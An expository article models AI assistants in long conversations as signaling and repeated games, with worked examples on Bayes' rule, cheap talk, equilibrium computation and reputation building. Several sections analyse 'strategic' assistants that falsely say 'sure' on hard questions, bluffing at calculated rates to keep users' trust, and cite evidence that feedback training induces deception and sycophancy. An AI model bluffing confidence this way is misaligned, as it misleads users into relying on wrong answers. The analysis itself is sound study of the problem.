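# Multi-stage signaling games and repeated interaction as models of AI assistants in long conversations

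## The signaling game in a single exchange

In game theory, a signaling game models a situation in which one party knows something that another would like to know. The informed party does something visible, then the uninformed party draws a conclusion from it and acts, and the result matters to both. Economists developed the theory in the 1970s and 1980s to study job applicants facing employers, firms advertising to customers, and drivers buying insurance. Biologists used similar reasoning to explain why a strong deer grows antlers larger than it needs.

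The model also fits a conversation with an AI assistant. An answer may be solid or close to a guess, and the user often cannot tell which from the wording alone. The assistant cannot see who is typing or why. A long conversation consists of many such exchanges, and each side can use what it learns in one exchange in the next. The theory of multi-stage signaling games and repeated interaction covers these sequences, and nearly all its vocabulary comes from the single exchange.

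### Sender, receiver, type and signal

*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) sets out the basic model, which has two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender has a *type*, which is whatever she privately knows about herself. The receiver starts with a *prior*, a probability for each type the sender might be, and both players know the prior. The sender learns her type and chooses a *signal*. The receiver sees the signal but not the type, and chooses an action. The game then ends, and each player gets a payoff that may depend on the type, the signal and the action. A *strategy* for the sender is a rule that assigns a signal (or a lottery over signals) to every type, and a strategy for the receiver assigns an action to every signal.

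The term "signal" covers more than messages. A refusal, a hedge or a choice of vocabulary is also a signal if the other side can observe it and draw conclusions from it.

Either party to a conversation can be the sender. When the assistant answers, it may have information about how reliable the answer is, and its type might be whether it reports that information honestly. The user is then the receiver, and her action is to rely on the answer or check it. When the user asks a question, she is the sender, and she knows her own purpose and expertise. A question about which cleaning products react dangerously may come from a worried parent or from someone who wants to hurt a neighbor, and the assistant has to decide how much to tell based on the wording. A single question and answer therefore contains two signaling problems, though most models treat one at a time.

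The receiver's revised probability after seeing the signal is the *posterior*, and Bayes' rule gives it. For a type *t* and a signal *s*,

$$\Pr(t \mid s)=\frac{\Pr(s \mid t)\,\Pr(t)}{\sum_{t'}\Pr(s \mid t')\,\Pr(t')}.$$

Suppose that one in five people who ask an assistant about a certain drug are clinicians, and that 80 percent of the clinicians and 10 percent of the other users use the technical name of a side effect. Out of 100 people asking, 16 clinicians and 8 others use the technical name. An assistant that sees the term should raise its probability that the user is a clinician from 1/5 to 16/24, or two thirds. Plain wording should lower it to about 5 percent, since 4 clinicians and 72 others use plain wording.

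The awkward term in the formula is Pr(*s* | *t*), the probability that a given type sends a given signal. In the drug example, its value was assumed. In a game, it comes from the sender's strategy, which she chooses based on how she expects the receiver to respond, and that response depends on the posterior. If clinical vocabulary gets fuller answers, more laypeople will use it, and the share who do will rise above 10 percent.

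### Equilibrium

A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs that are consistent with each other. Magazinnik's MIT lecture slides, *Dynamic Games of Incomplete Information*, define it through a few requirements. The player whose turn it is must hold a belief about what has happened so far. The player's move and all their planned later moves must be the best available, given that belief and the other player's strategy. Beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

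In a *separating* equilibrium, each type sends a different signal, so the receiver learns the type for certain. In a *pooling* equilibrium, all types send the same signal, so the receiver's posterior equals the prior. Equilibria between these two are *semi-separating*, meaning the signal shifts the receiver's belief but leaves some uncertainty about the type.

The beer-quiche game is a standard example of how to check a candidate equilibrium. The sender, who is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. An opponent sees the choice and decides whether to duel. Either type of sender gets 2 for avoiding a duel and another 1 for having the breakfast it prefers, which is beer for the strong type and quiche for the weak type. The opponent gets 1 for dueling a weak sender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise.

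Separation, in which the strong sender drinks beer and the weak sender eats quiche, is not an equilibrium. The opponent would duel every quiche eater, which leaves the weak sender with 1, and she could get 2 by switching to beer. Both types drinking beer is an equilibrium if the opponent would duel anyone who ate quiche. The opponent learns nothing from the beer, keeps the prior of 0.9 that the sender is strong, and does better leaving the sender alone (an expected 0.9) than dueling (0.1). The weak sender prefers 2 with beer to 1 with quiche, and the strong sender has no reason to switch either.

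This equilibrium depends on what the opponent would believe on seeing quiche, which neither type eats. Bayes' rule can't determine that belief, because it would divide zero by zero, so the definition of equilibrium lets the opponent believe almost anything. Wolitzky (2024), in *Signaling Games*, gives this freedom as the reason signaling games often have many equilibria. In another equilibrium of the beer-quiche game, both types eat quiche because the opponent would take a beer drinker to be weak. Game theorists have proposed rules for excluding such cases. Under the best known, the *intuitive criterion* of the economists In-Koo Cho and David Kreps, the opponent considers which types could possibly gain from the unexpected signal. A weak sender who eats quiche without a fight already gets 3, and beer could get her at most 2. Only a strong sender could gain from beer, so the opponent should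 take beer as a sign of strength, and the strong sender will then order it.

The same gap exists for assistants. If every assistant a user has met always gives an answer, she can't learn from experience what a bare "I don't know" means. She might take it for honesty or incompetence, and either interpretation is compatible with equilibrium as long as no assistant ever says it.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

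Types that would like to imitate each other can still separate if the signal is harder for some of them to send than for others. Spence (1973) gave this classic answer in *Job Market Signaling*. In his numerical example, an employer faces two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to him, and cannot tell them apart when he hires. Education adds nothing to anyone's productivity, but acquiring *y* units of it takes *y* units of effort for the less productive workers and only *y*/2 for the more productive ones.

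Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker stays out of school if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, that is, if *y\** is above 1. A more productive worker goes to school if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, that is, if *y\** is below 2. Any cutoff between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups completely, and the employer's experience confirms his initial belief. Separation requires the signal to cost less for more productive workers. If it cost everyone the same, both groups would respond to the wage offer in the same way, and the employer could not tell them apart by their education. Separation can also leave both groups worse off. If the groups are equal in size and nobody signals, everyone earns 1.5, which is more than either group earns under separation after subtracting the cost of education.

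Most messages between a user and an assistant are as easy to send when they are false as when they are true. Anyone can type "I'm a nurse" as easily as a nurse can, and an assistant can generate "I'm sure" just as easily when it is false. Economists call messages *cheap talk* when sending them has no direct effect on the sender's payoff and binds nobody. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows this with a job applicant named Sally, whose ability is equally likely to be high or low, and an employer named Rayco, which has a demanding and an undemanding job to fill. If each type of Sally is happiest in the job that suits her, she tells Rayco which type she is, and Rayco believes her because a lie would land her in the wrong job.

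They then change only Sally's preferences, so that she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better. A low-ability Sally would now claim high ability too, so the claim carries no information. Rayco has to rely on its prior, which with the example's payoffs means giving everyone the undemanding job, including a high-ability Sally who told the truth.

Farrell and Rabin also point out that talk can convey nothing even when nobody has a reason to lie. If the receiver ignores all talk, the sender may as well talk at random, and if the sender talks at random, the receiver is right to ignore it. This *babbling* equilibrium exists in every cheap-talk game. They reasonably find it absurd as a prediction for people who share a language and have no conflict. But Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Cheap Talk* that every equilibrium is uninformative when the sender wants the same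 action from the receiver regardless of the truth and the action is a yes or no. Crawford and Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that when aims partly conflict, talk can still convey some information, with the sender revealing only the range her information falls in.

Some messages from an assistant are better than cheap talk. Code that passes the user's own tests, or a proof she can check line by line, is close to what Sobel calls *verifiable information*, where each type of sender has a signal that no other type can send. The game also changes when the sender has *commitment*, meaning that it fixes in advance a rule for what it will say given what it knows, and the receiver can count on it to follow that rule. In cheap talk, the sender chooses its message after learning the facts.

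### An assistant that says "sure"

Suppose, for example, that half of all questions are easy and half are hard. An assistant answers easy questions correctly with probability 0.9 and hard ones with probability 0.3. The assistant can tell which kind a question is, but the user cannot. With each answer, the assistant says either "sure" or "unsure".

Assistants come in two types. An honest assistant says "sure" on easy questions and "unsure" on hard ones, whatever the consequences. Sobel's glossary calls a player tied to a fixed rule like this a *behavioral type*. A strategic assistant earns 1 whenever the user relies on its answer, right or wrong, and 0 when she does not. "Strategic" describes the pattern of behavior and does not imply that anyone planned it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Bidokhti, 2026), which models assistants that report their own confidence, cites earlier evidence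 that the common practice of tuning models on human feedback can induce deception and sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user regardless of the truth.

The user gains 3 if she relies on a right answer, loses 7 if she relies on a wrong one, and gets 0 if she looks the matter up herself. Relying on an answer that is right with probability *p* brings her 3*p* − 7(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 7, on average, so she relies on it only if *p* is at least 0.7. Without any signal, *p* is the average of 0.9 and 0.3, which is 0.6, so she would look everything up. The assistant is useful to her only if hearing "sure" raises *p* above 0.7.

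Let *h* be the share of honest assistants. The user knows *h* but not which type she is talking to. Suppose strategic assistants always say "sure", and take *h* = 0.8 first. Of 100 questions, 80 go to honest assistants, which say "sure" on the 40 easy ones. The other 20 go to strategic assistants, which say "sure" on all of them, 10 easy and 10 hard. Of the 60 "sure" answers, 45 of the 50 on easy questions are right, and 3 of the 10 on hard questions are right. In total, 48 of the 60 are right, a share of 0.8, so the user relies on them.

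For any *h*, the assistant says "sure" with probability *h*/2 + (1 − *h*), which equals (2 − *h*)/2. Every easy question gets a "sure" from both types, so "sure" and "easy" occur together with probability 1/2. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\Pr(\text{easy}\mid\text{sure})=\frac{1/2}{(2-h)/2}=\frac{1}{2-h},$$

$$\Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{sure})=0.3+0.6\cdot\frac{1}{2-h}.$$

The second expression reaches 0.7 when 2 − *h* is at most 1.5, which means when *h* is at least 0.5.

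| Honest share *h* | "Sure" answer is right | Assistant is honest, given "sure" | Does the user rely on "sure"? | User's average gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.14 | No | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.33 | Just willing | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.67 | Yes | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | Yes | 1 |

Only honest assistants say "unsure", and only on hard questions, so an "unsure" answer is right with probability 0.3 and the user ignores it. When *h* is above 0.5, a strategic assistant earns 1 by saying "sure" and 0 by saying "unsure", so it has no reason to deviate. The strategies and beliefs therefore form a semi-separating perfect Bayesian equilibrium. An "unsure" answer reveals that the assistant is honest. Strategic assistants say "sure" more often than honest ones do, so hearing it makes the user slightly more suspicious. At *h* = 0.8, her probability that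 the assistant is honest falls to two thirds.

When *h* is below 0.5, the user does not rely on "sure" from any assistant. An honest assistant's "sure" is still right nine times in ten, and relying on it would bring her an average of 2, but she cannot tell it apart from a strategic assistant's. The strategic assistants earn nothing either. They cannot make "sure" credible again by saying "unsure" on enough hard questions, because once the user started to rely on "sure", each of them would gain by saying it on hard questions too. No equilibrium with *h* below 0.5 has any reliance in it, because the average answer is right with probability only 0.6. At most one of the two signals can therefore reach an accuracy of 0.7, and the strategic assistants would all switch to that signal and bring its accuracy back below 0.7.

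The assistants would do better if they could commit to a rule for when to say "sure". In the worst case, where no assistants are honest, suppose they bind themselves to say "sure" on every easy question and on exactly half of the hard ones. A "sure" answer is then right with probability 0.7, which is just high enough for the user to rely on it. She does so on three quarters of all questions, whereas without commitment she would rely on none. Only the assistants benefit, since her average gain is still zero.

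The threshold at 0.5 is a special case of a published result. Arghal and colleagues study two rounds of a richer game, in which assistants also differ in ability. For the last round they define a "trust index" as the odds that a confident report comes from an easy task rather than a bluff on a hard one. In the "sure" example these odds are 1/(1 − *h*), and their condition for reliance is odds of at least 2, which again gives a threshold of *h* = 0.5. If *h* is between one half and two thirds, the example can also have an odd equilibrium in which strategic assistants say "sure" only on hard questions. Neither signal then reaches 0.7, so the user relies on neither, and no single assistant gains by changing its strategy. Arghal and colleagues exclude such cases by dropping any last-round equilibrium when another is better for both sides.

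The same arithmetic applies when the roles are reversed and the user tells the assistant her purpose. Suppose a share *h* of users tell the truth about why they are asking, and the rest claim whatever purpose will get them an answer. If the assistant should help only when the purpose is probably good, then below some value of *h* it will refuse everyone who claims that purpose, including a real nurse.

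### What the single exchange leaves out

Spence confined his model to markets with many senders, each of whom appears too rarely to invest in a reputation for truthful signaling. He remarked that the cost of the signal serves the same purpose for them as reputation does for more prominent players. Job seekers fit that description, but an assistant that one person consults twenty times a day appears often enough to build a reputation.

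In the one-round game the user has no memory, so she meets every "sure" with the same prior *h*, even if yesterday's "sure" was wrong. The strategic assistant has no future rounds to consider, so it loses nothing when a bluff fails. What the user reveals about her purpose or expertise affects only the current answer. She also never uses the posterior she gets from Bayes' rule. Suppose again that *h* = 0.8, and that the user relies on a "sure" answer that turns out to be wrong. Strategic assistants are wrong on 40 percent of their "sure" answers and honest ones on 10 percent, so her probability that this assistant is honest drops to one third. If she used that as *h* for her next question, she would no longer rely on the assistant at all.

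## From one exchange to many: the multi-stage game

A user who asks the same assistant twenty questions repeats the single exchange twenty times. Game theorists call the repeated exchange the *stage game*. The *history* is everything both players have observed so far, which in a conversation is the transcript. A strategy now assigns a move to every history a player might face. Payoffs add up over the rounds, and later rounds often count for less.

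### Types, beliefs and surprises

*Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1991) gives the standard account of equilibrium in such games. It covers finite games in which chance draws the players' types once, before the first round, and independently of each other. In each round the players act, sometimes simultaneously, and then see each other's actions, while their types stay private.

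The requirements of perfect Bayesian equilibrium carry over from the single exchange, but a move that no type should make is harder to handle. In the beer-quiche game, an opponent who sees the unexpected breakfast makes one decision and the game ends, whereas a player in a multi-stage game has to keep playing after such a move and needs a belief for every round that follows.

Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, summarizes the restrictions that Fudenberg and Tirole place on these beliefs. The belief about a player at the start of a round may depend only on the history at the start of the previous round and on what that player did during it. It must follow Bayes' rule where the rule applies, and beliefs about different players must stay independent. Manea (2010), in the MIT lecture notes *14.126 Game Theory*, also lists the condition that Bayes' rule applies again after a surprise.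 So a user who decides after a baffling answer that the assistant is probably strategic can't drop that view a round later without new evidence.

Economists call the restriction to a player's own conduct "no signaling what you don't know". An example adapted from Watson shows what can happen without it. A seller picks a test without knowing whether the product is good, which it is half the time. The buyer sees which test the seller picked and whether the product passed. She gains 1 from buying a good product and loses 2 from buying a bad one. The seller does best with a lenient test that passes every good product and half of the bad ones, because a product that passes then has a two-thirds chance of being good, just enough for her to buy. Under the loosest definition of equilibrium, though, the buyer may take the choice of a lenient test as proof that the product is bad, even though the seller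 doesn't know either. The seller may then choose a fully revealing test to avoid that reaction.

This game lies outside Fudenberg and Tirole's class, and Watson complains that much applied work excludes such beliefs without stating the condition that excludes them. Manea finds no single clear definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium in the literature and prefers the stricter *sequential equilibrium*, which derives beliefs by supposing that players make every possible move by mistake with some tiny probability. Watson observes that practitioners rarely use sequential equilibrium, partly because suitable mistakes are cumbersome to construct and partly because it is not defined for games with infinitely many actions.

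In the "sure" example, the assistant's honesty is a fixed type, while the difficulty of the question, also private information, is drawn at random each round. The user can learn the assistant's type once and for all, but she always depends on its message to judge how hard the next question is. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, sort private information by whose later payoffs it affects, and find no signaling about information that won't affect anyone's payoffs from the next move on. A question's difficulty is information of this sort once the user has decided whether to rely on the answer, but the assistant's honesty still matters.

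Some private information falls between these two cases, such as a user's purpose that stays the same for ten messages and then changes. Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015) allow for this in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games* by letting each player's type change at random between rounds, with probabilities that depend on the current type and the latest moves.

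### The current belief as the state of play

Suppose the honest share in the earlier "sure" example is 0.8. Strategic assistants say "sure" to everything, and the user learns after each "sure" answer whether it was right. Each round has three possible outcomes for her.

| What the user sees | Probability | Belief that the assistant is honest |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure", and the answer is right | 0.48 | 0.75 |
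| "Sure", and the answer is wrong | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| "Unsure" | 0.40 | 1 |

Weighting the beliefs by their probabilities gives 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.40, which is 0.8, the belief she started with. This holds for any fixed type *t* and any set of observations *s*, because

$$\sum_s \Pr(s)\,\Pr(t\mid s)=\sum_s \Pr(t,s)=\Pr(t).$$

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*. If the user expects the next answer to make her more trusting on average, she should already be more trusting.

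The equality holds only for her own expectation. An honest assistant expects her belief to rise to about 0.85, and a strategic one expects it to fall to about 0.58. She doesn't know which she is facing, so her expectation is the average of the two figures, weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, which is again 0.8. The equality also requires her to be right about how each type behaves. If a user is wrong about that, her belief can drift steadily in one direction.

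The example also shows how a belief can replace a transcript. The user starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favor of honesty. A "sure" answer multiplies those odds by 3/4 if it is right and by 1/8 if it is wrong. One of each, in either order, brings the odds to 3 to 8, or a belief of 0.27, so two different transcripts leave her in the same position.

Because of the multiplication, five right "sure" answers in a row bring her belief down to 0.49, just below the level at which she relies on the assistant. An honest assistant would get five easy questions in a row only once in 32 times, so an unbroken run of "sure" answers looks suspicious even when they are all right. This assumes that strategic assistants keep to their one-round strategy, though they may not want to if she reacts this way.

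Vasal and colleagues prove in two steps that the replacement works in general. First, a player can discard the record of their own past types and keep only the current one. Second, players can replace the public record with the common belief about everyone's current type. Strategies based only on this belief and a player's own type can reach any payoffs that strategies based on the full history can. A *Markov equilibrium* is an equilibrium in which the past matters only through such a summary. Vasal and colleagues call theirs "structured", and no player could gain by switching from it to a strategy that uses the full history.

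The replacement doesn't preserve every equilibrium. A user might refuse to rely on an assistant for exactly three rounds after any wrong "sure", whatever she believes about its honesty, and the threat might keep the assistant careful. Ouyang and colleagues point out that players can coordinate such punishments using information that doesn't affect payoffs. A theory based only on beliefs leaves out those equilibria, and the usual defense is that simpler strategies are more plausible.

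### Computing an equilibrium

A player's best move depends on beliefs, which depend on the strategies that produced the moves. Guessing a strategy and checking it was easy in the single exchange, but with many rounds a strategy must specify a move for every possible history. Three possible observations per round give about 3.5 billion histories after 20 rounds, and the number of possible strategies is exponential in the number of histories. Vasal (2018), in *Sequential decomposition of repeated games with asymmetric information and dependent states*, therefore describes the computation needed to find an equilibrium as growing double-exponentially with time.

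*Sequential decomposition* reduces the computation by treating the belief as the state of the game. The method first solves the last round for every possible belief and records what each type earns at each one. It then moves back one round at a time, adding the recorded earnings to the current payoff before solving each round. After reaching the first round, it works forward from the actual prior, reading off the strategies and updating the belief by Bayes' rule.

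Two rounds of the "sure" example are enough to show the steps. Suppose the honest share is 0.8 and the second question counts twice as much for the assistant as the first. In the last round, a strategic assistant earns 2 if the user's belief is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. At exactly 0.5, the user is indifferent between relying on "sure" and not, so she may rely on it any fraction of the time.

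Suppose the strategic assistant gets a hard question in the first round. If the user expects strategic assistants always to say "sure", a bluff earns 1 now. It also has a 0.3 chance of being right, which would keep her belief above 0.5 and earn 2 later, so a bluff earns 1.6 on average. Saying "unsure" earns nothing now but would convince her that the assistant is honest, which earns 2 later, so the assistant would say "unsure". But if she expects strategic assistants to say "unsure" to hard questions, both types behave identically and nothing she sees changes her belief. A bluff then earns 1 now and 2 later, so the assistant would go back to bluffing.

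In equilibrium, strategic assistants bluff on three sevenths of hard questions. At that rate, a wrong "sure" lowers her belief to exactly 0.5. If she then relies on the next "sure" with probability 2/7, bluffing and admitting doubt both earn the assistant 2, so it has no reason to change how often it bluffs.

In each of these trials, the user interpreted messages by the strategy she expected, even when the assistant considered a different one, so a deviation changed what she saw but not how she interpreted it. Each round therefore requires finding a strategy that is still the best choice when the other side expects it. Vasal and colleagues stress this because ordinary optimization would let the player's choice also change the rule for updating beliefs, which gives the wrong equation.

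With this method, the work grows linearly with the number of rounds. Vasal makes no claim about how hard each round is to solve, and a solution may not exist. Every finite game of this kind has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but it may not have one in which players look only at beliefs. Ouyang and colleagues, who independently developed a similar decomposition, prove existence for a subclass of games. Having many types is also a problem, because the method has to solve every round at every possible belief, and a belief takes one number to describe with two types but 49 with fifty.

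Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, work on the whole tree of possible moves instead. They adapt *counterfactual regret minimization*, a method that goes through a game many times and tracks the regret for every available action at each decision point, meaning how much better that action would have done. The method shifts probability toward actions with high regret. The original version gives little weight to decision points that play rarely reaches, so it can leave foolish behavior there. Konicki and colleagues evaluate each decision point as if play had reached it. After every pass, they recompute beliefs using Bayes' rule where it applies and otherwise split the probability equally among the most plausible histories.

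Konicki and colleagues prove that the method converges in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, which is not usually the case for a user and an assistant. For other games the evidence is experimental, and good. In about 1,200 test games derived from a card game, with payoffs on the order of 10, the most a player could gain by changing a single decision averaged 0.010 after 500 passes and 0.007 after 5,000. In about 800 larger games, the averages were 0.011 and 0.010. The method took longer than the original, but its running time was of the same order of magnitude. They also used it to choose which strategies to add to a simplified model of a bigger game. This mostly helped in a card game where one player's information about the situation stayed incomplete, but made no clear difference in a bargaining game.

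The work in their method grows with the size of the tree, which grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so long games still take a lot of computation. Both methods also need a list of the possible moves. Free text allows too many possible messages to list, so models of conversation reduce each message to a few options such as "sure" and "unsure".

### What time does to costly signals

In Spence's model, workers finish their education before any employer makes an offer. Suppose instead that employers can make offers at any time, and that only productive workers enroll. A student who turns up on the first day has then shown that she is productive. An employer could immediately offer her almost the full wage, and she would accept, since further study would take effort and reveal nothing more about her. But if one day of school is enough to earn that wage, less productive workers will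 enroll for a day too, and enrollment will no longer distinguish them from productive workers. This is the *unravelling* of a costly signal. A binding promise to finish the course would prevent it, but students can't make one.

Formal analysis complicates this argument. In *Signalling in a Dynamic Labour Market* (1990), Nöldeke and van Damme let employers make offers at any time and give workers no way to commit. They find many equilibria, some of which sustain implicit collusion. In the first version of the paper, *Signaling in a Dynamic Labor Market* (1987), they reported that plausible equilibria separate the workers almost perfectly if offers come often enough and the game lasts long enough.

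The economist Jeroen Swinkels showed in 1999 that whether early job offers undermine education as a signal depends on who sees the offers. When offers are public, a student who turns one down shows other employers that she expects to do better. Early offers then attract mainly less productive students, so employers have little reason to make them. When offers are private, other employers learn nothing from a refusal, so productive students accept early, and if education is purely a signal, nobody acquires any. The outcome therefore depends on *monitoring*, what a player gets to observe about the other's past conduct.

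Chance events can also make signaling continue over time. In *Dynamic Education Signaling with Dropout* (Dilme and Li, 2012), students pay for education as they go, and chance forces some to leave before graduation. Leaving early therefore doesn't prove low productivity, so less productive students can hide among the unlucky ones and don't all have to reveal themselves on the first day.

A sender may keep sending costly signals even after the receiver is certain of her type. *Repeated signaling games* (Kaya, 2009) studies senders whose type persists and whose actions everyone sees. It finds that a large class of signal sequences, some of them complex, can separate a strong type from a weak one. Kaya's 2005 version adds that many of the least costly sequences include costly signals after the receiver is certain. *Repeated Signalling and Reputation* uses a refinement to select an equilibrium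 in which types separate at the lowest possible cost in each period.

A sender may have reason to keep paying because of what the receiver would believe if she stopped. If the receiver is certain that the sender is strong, and strong senders always pay, a missed payment has probability zero, so Bayes' rule doesn't apply. The receiver may then conclude that the sender was weak all along. Vasal and colleagues instead assume that the belief about a fixed type stays the same after a move of probability zero, so a sender who has once convinced the receiver can stop paying without changing the belief. They acknowledge that their rule is one of many and that another would produce different equilibria.

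Assistants face the same choice in how they treat users. Someone who writes several careful technical questions spends effort to look like a professional. If the assistant treats her as one from then on, whatever she asks, a person with bad intentions has to keep up the effort only until that point. If a strange request can revive the assistant's doubt, the impostor has to keep up the effort throughout the conversation, but real professionals also have to keep proving themselves.

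### When the sender cannot see what the receiver concluded

In all these games the sender can work out what the receiver believes, because both have seen the same moves. An assistant that has just explained compound interest can't work out what the user believes from its record of the explanation, because the user may have misread a step and said nothing.

*Signaling with Private Monitoring* (Cisternas and Kolb, 2020) studies a leader and a follower with this problem. The leader knows the state of the world, a number *θ*, and wants her action to be close both to *θ* and to the follower's action. The follower sees her actions only through noise, and only he knows what he saw. He is *myopic*, meaning he considers only his current payoff, and he tries to match her action. The paper compares a leader who sees the follower's actions exactly with one who doesn't see them at all.

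With perfect feedback, the leader can infer the follower's belief from his action. Her action is a weighted average of *θ* and that belief. The weight on *θ* starts above one half and falls to one half by the end, because she gains less from teaching him as the remaining time shrinks and his belief becomes harder to change.

Without feedback, she has to estimate his belief from her own past actions. Let *μ* be the follower's initial estimate of *θ*, *γ⁰* his initial uncertainty (measured as a variance) and *γ* his current uncertainty. In equilibrium, the leader's estimate of his belief is

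$$M=\left(1-\frac{\gamma}{\gamma^0}\right)\theta+\frac{\gamma}{\gamma^0}\,\mu.$$

Once the follower's uncertainty has fallen to a quarter of its initial value, the leader expects his estimate to have moved three quarters of the way from its starting point to the true *θ*. A leader with a higher *θ* has taken higher actions, so she expects the follower's estimate to be higher. Because she wants to match him, she then takes even higher actions. This makes her actions depend more strongly on *θ*, so the follower can learn more from them. Cisternas and Kolb call this the *history-inference effect*.

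As a result, a perfectly patient leader without feedback signals less strongly at the start, but her follower knows more by the end than he would if she had feedback. The team still does worse because the follower learns only when the leader does something he couldn't predict, and at those moments their actions are poorly coordinated. Without feedback, she also can't adjust to his misunderstandings.

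The model has normally distributed noise, quadratic payoffs and a receiver who never thinks ahead, so we can't use it to estimate how large the effect would be in a conversation. But the mechanism seems likely to carry over. An assistant whose later answers build on its earlier explanations relies on its own past output to estimate what the user knows. Asking a question to check her understanding would give the assistant some of the missing feedback. The user is uncertain too, because she doesn't see what the assistant has inferred about her.

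### Three timescales for a deployed assistant

An assistant's *weights*, the numbers set by training, stay fixed during a conversation, but its answers still change as the transcript grows because the transcript is part of the input. The multi-stage game fits best within a single conversation, since both sides have the same record of messages. The fit is imperfect because the user may check answers elsewhere without saying so, and the assistant's answers may not change as Bayes' rule requires.

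A user keeps her opinion of the assistant from one conversation to the next, but an assistant without stored memory starts each conversation from its prior about her, so a nurse has to explain every time that she is a nurse. A memory feature carries some information over, but the stored note would have to preserve uncertainty to work like a belief in the theory. In the earlier example, a technical term raised the probability that a user is a clinician to two thirds. A note that reads "user is a clinician" turns this into certainty, and under Bayes' rule no later evidence can lower a probability of 1.

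Over months, the developer retrains or replaces the assistant. It can draw on conversations and ratings from many people, so any one user has little influence on the next version. The user also has to allow for a change in the assistant's type. Suppose that a wrong "sure" has lowered her belief that the assistant is honest to one third, and that an update has a 40 percent chance of replacing the assistant with a fresh draw from a population in which 80 percent are honest. Her belief should rise to 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.52, which is enough for her to rely on "sure" again. If the developer doesn't announce the update, the user can't know when to make this adjustment.

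### Who the player is

A serious objection to this whole approach is that an assistant with fixed weights need not choose as a player in a game does, by comparing the available moves and picking the best one. For any transcript, the weights determine the probability of each possible reply, whether or not that reply serves anyone's interest. On this view, every assistant is a behavioral type, and it is a mistake to speak of its incentives.

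The usual reply is that a strategy is also a fixed rule. It assigns a move to every history, and equilibrium requires only that no other rule would earn the player more. Training compares rules by the reward they earn and keeps the better ones, so the resulting rule may look like one that a player chose well. Biologists reason the same way about animals. Selection favors deer whose antler size brings them more offspring, even though no deer calculates the best size.

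The reply is partly right, but it doesn't justify assuming perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Training can favor good behavior only in situations that occur in training. A rule can therefore earn the highest average reward and still produce bad behavior after a history that never came up, which perfect Bayesian equilibrium doesn't allow. Selection by reward leads at best to the weaker *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could do better on average by switching strategies. Cisternas and Kolb avoid this problem because the noise in their model prevents a player from ever being certain that the other has departed from the equilibrium strategy. An assistant that chooses its words partly at random could likewise produce almost any transcript, but most long transcripts are so improbable that training will never include them. How the assistant behaves in those conversations depends on how it generalizes.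 The reply also assumes that training rewards what the game defines as the assistant's payoff, and whether it does depends on the training method.

Who is playing may depend on the timescale. During a conversation, the user chooses and the assistant follows its rule. Between versions, the developer chooses the rule, with its own payoffs in revenue, ratings and safety. This is close to commitment, because the developer fixes the rule before the conversation begins. Commitment helped the assistants in the "sure" example, but it works only if users know the rule and can count on it. Most users can't inspect an assistant's weights or prevent an update, so they have to infer the rule from the answers. The multi-stage game then applies, with the rule itself as the assistant's type.

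## How a strategic assistant can build a reputation for honesty

In game theory, a player's *reputation* is the probability the other side currently assigns to that player being a particular type. An assistant's reputation for honesty is therefore the probability the user assigns to it being honest. A strategic assistant does better when this probability is high, so it may gain by acting like an honest one for a while. Economists have worked out how long such imitation lasts, and have also found that wanting a good reputation can make advice worse.

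### Why a small doubt is enough

The mechanism first appeared in a game about threats. The economist Reinhard Selten imagined a chain store with branches in many towns, facing one possible competitor in each town in turn. The competitor decides whether to enter the market. If it enters, the store either accepts the competition or starts a price war. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, use these payoffs, with *a* above 1 and *b* between 0 and 1:

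| What happens | Competitor gets | Store gets |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 0 | *a* |
| Competitor enters, store accepts | *b* | 0 |
| Competitor enters, store fights | *b* − 1 | −1 |

Selten showed that if everyone knows the payoffs, the store can't scare off later competitors by fighting the first few, even though that seems like the obvious strategy. In the last town, the store has nobody left to scare, so it accepts, and the competitor enters. In the town before that, a price war would cost the store 1 and change nothing in the last town, so the store accepts there too. The same argument applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

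In Kreps and Wilson's version, competitors assign a small probability *p* to the store being "strong", meaning that it enjoys price wars and always fights. A "weak" store has the payoffs in the table. Later competitors see what happened to earlier ones, so a weak store that accepts even once reveals its type, and everyone after that enters. If it fights, it loses 1 but may still pass for strong.

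In equilibrium, each move depends on the current belief *p* and on the number *n* of towns left, including the present one. The competitor stays out if *p* is above *bⁿ* and enters if *p* is below it. A weak store always accepts entry in the last town. In earlier towns, it always fights if *p* is at least *bⁿ*⁻¹. If *p* is lower, it fights with the probability that makes the belief exactly *bⁿ*⁻¹ after a fight. The next competitor is then indifferent and stays out with probability 1/*a*. Fighting therefore lowers the weak store's payoff by 1 now and raises its expected payoff by *a* × 1/*a* = 1 in the next town, so the store is indifferent between fighting and accepting.

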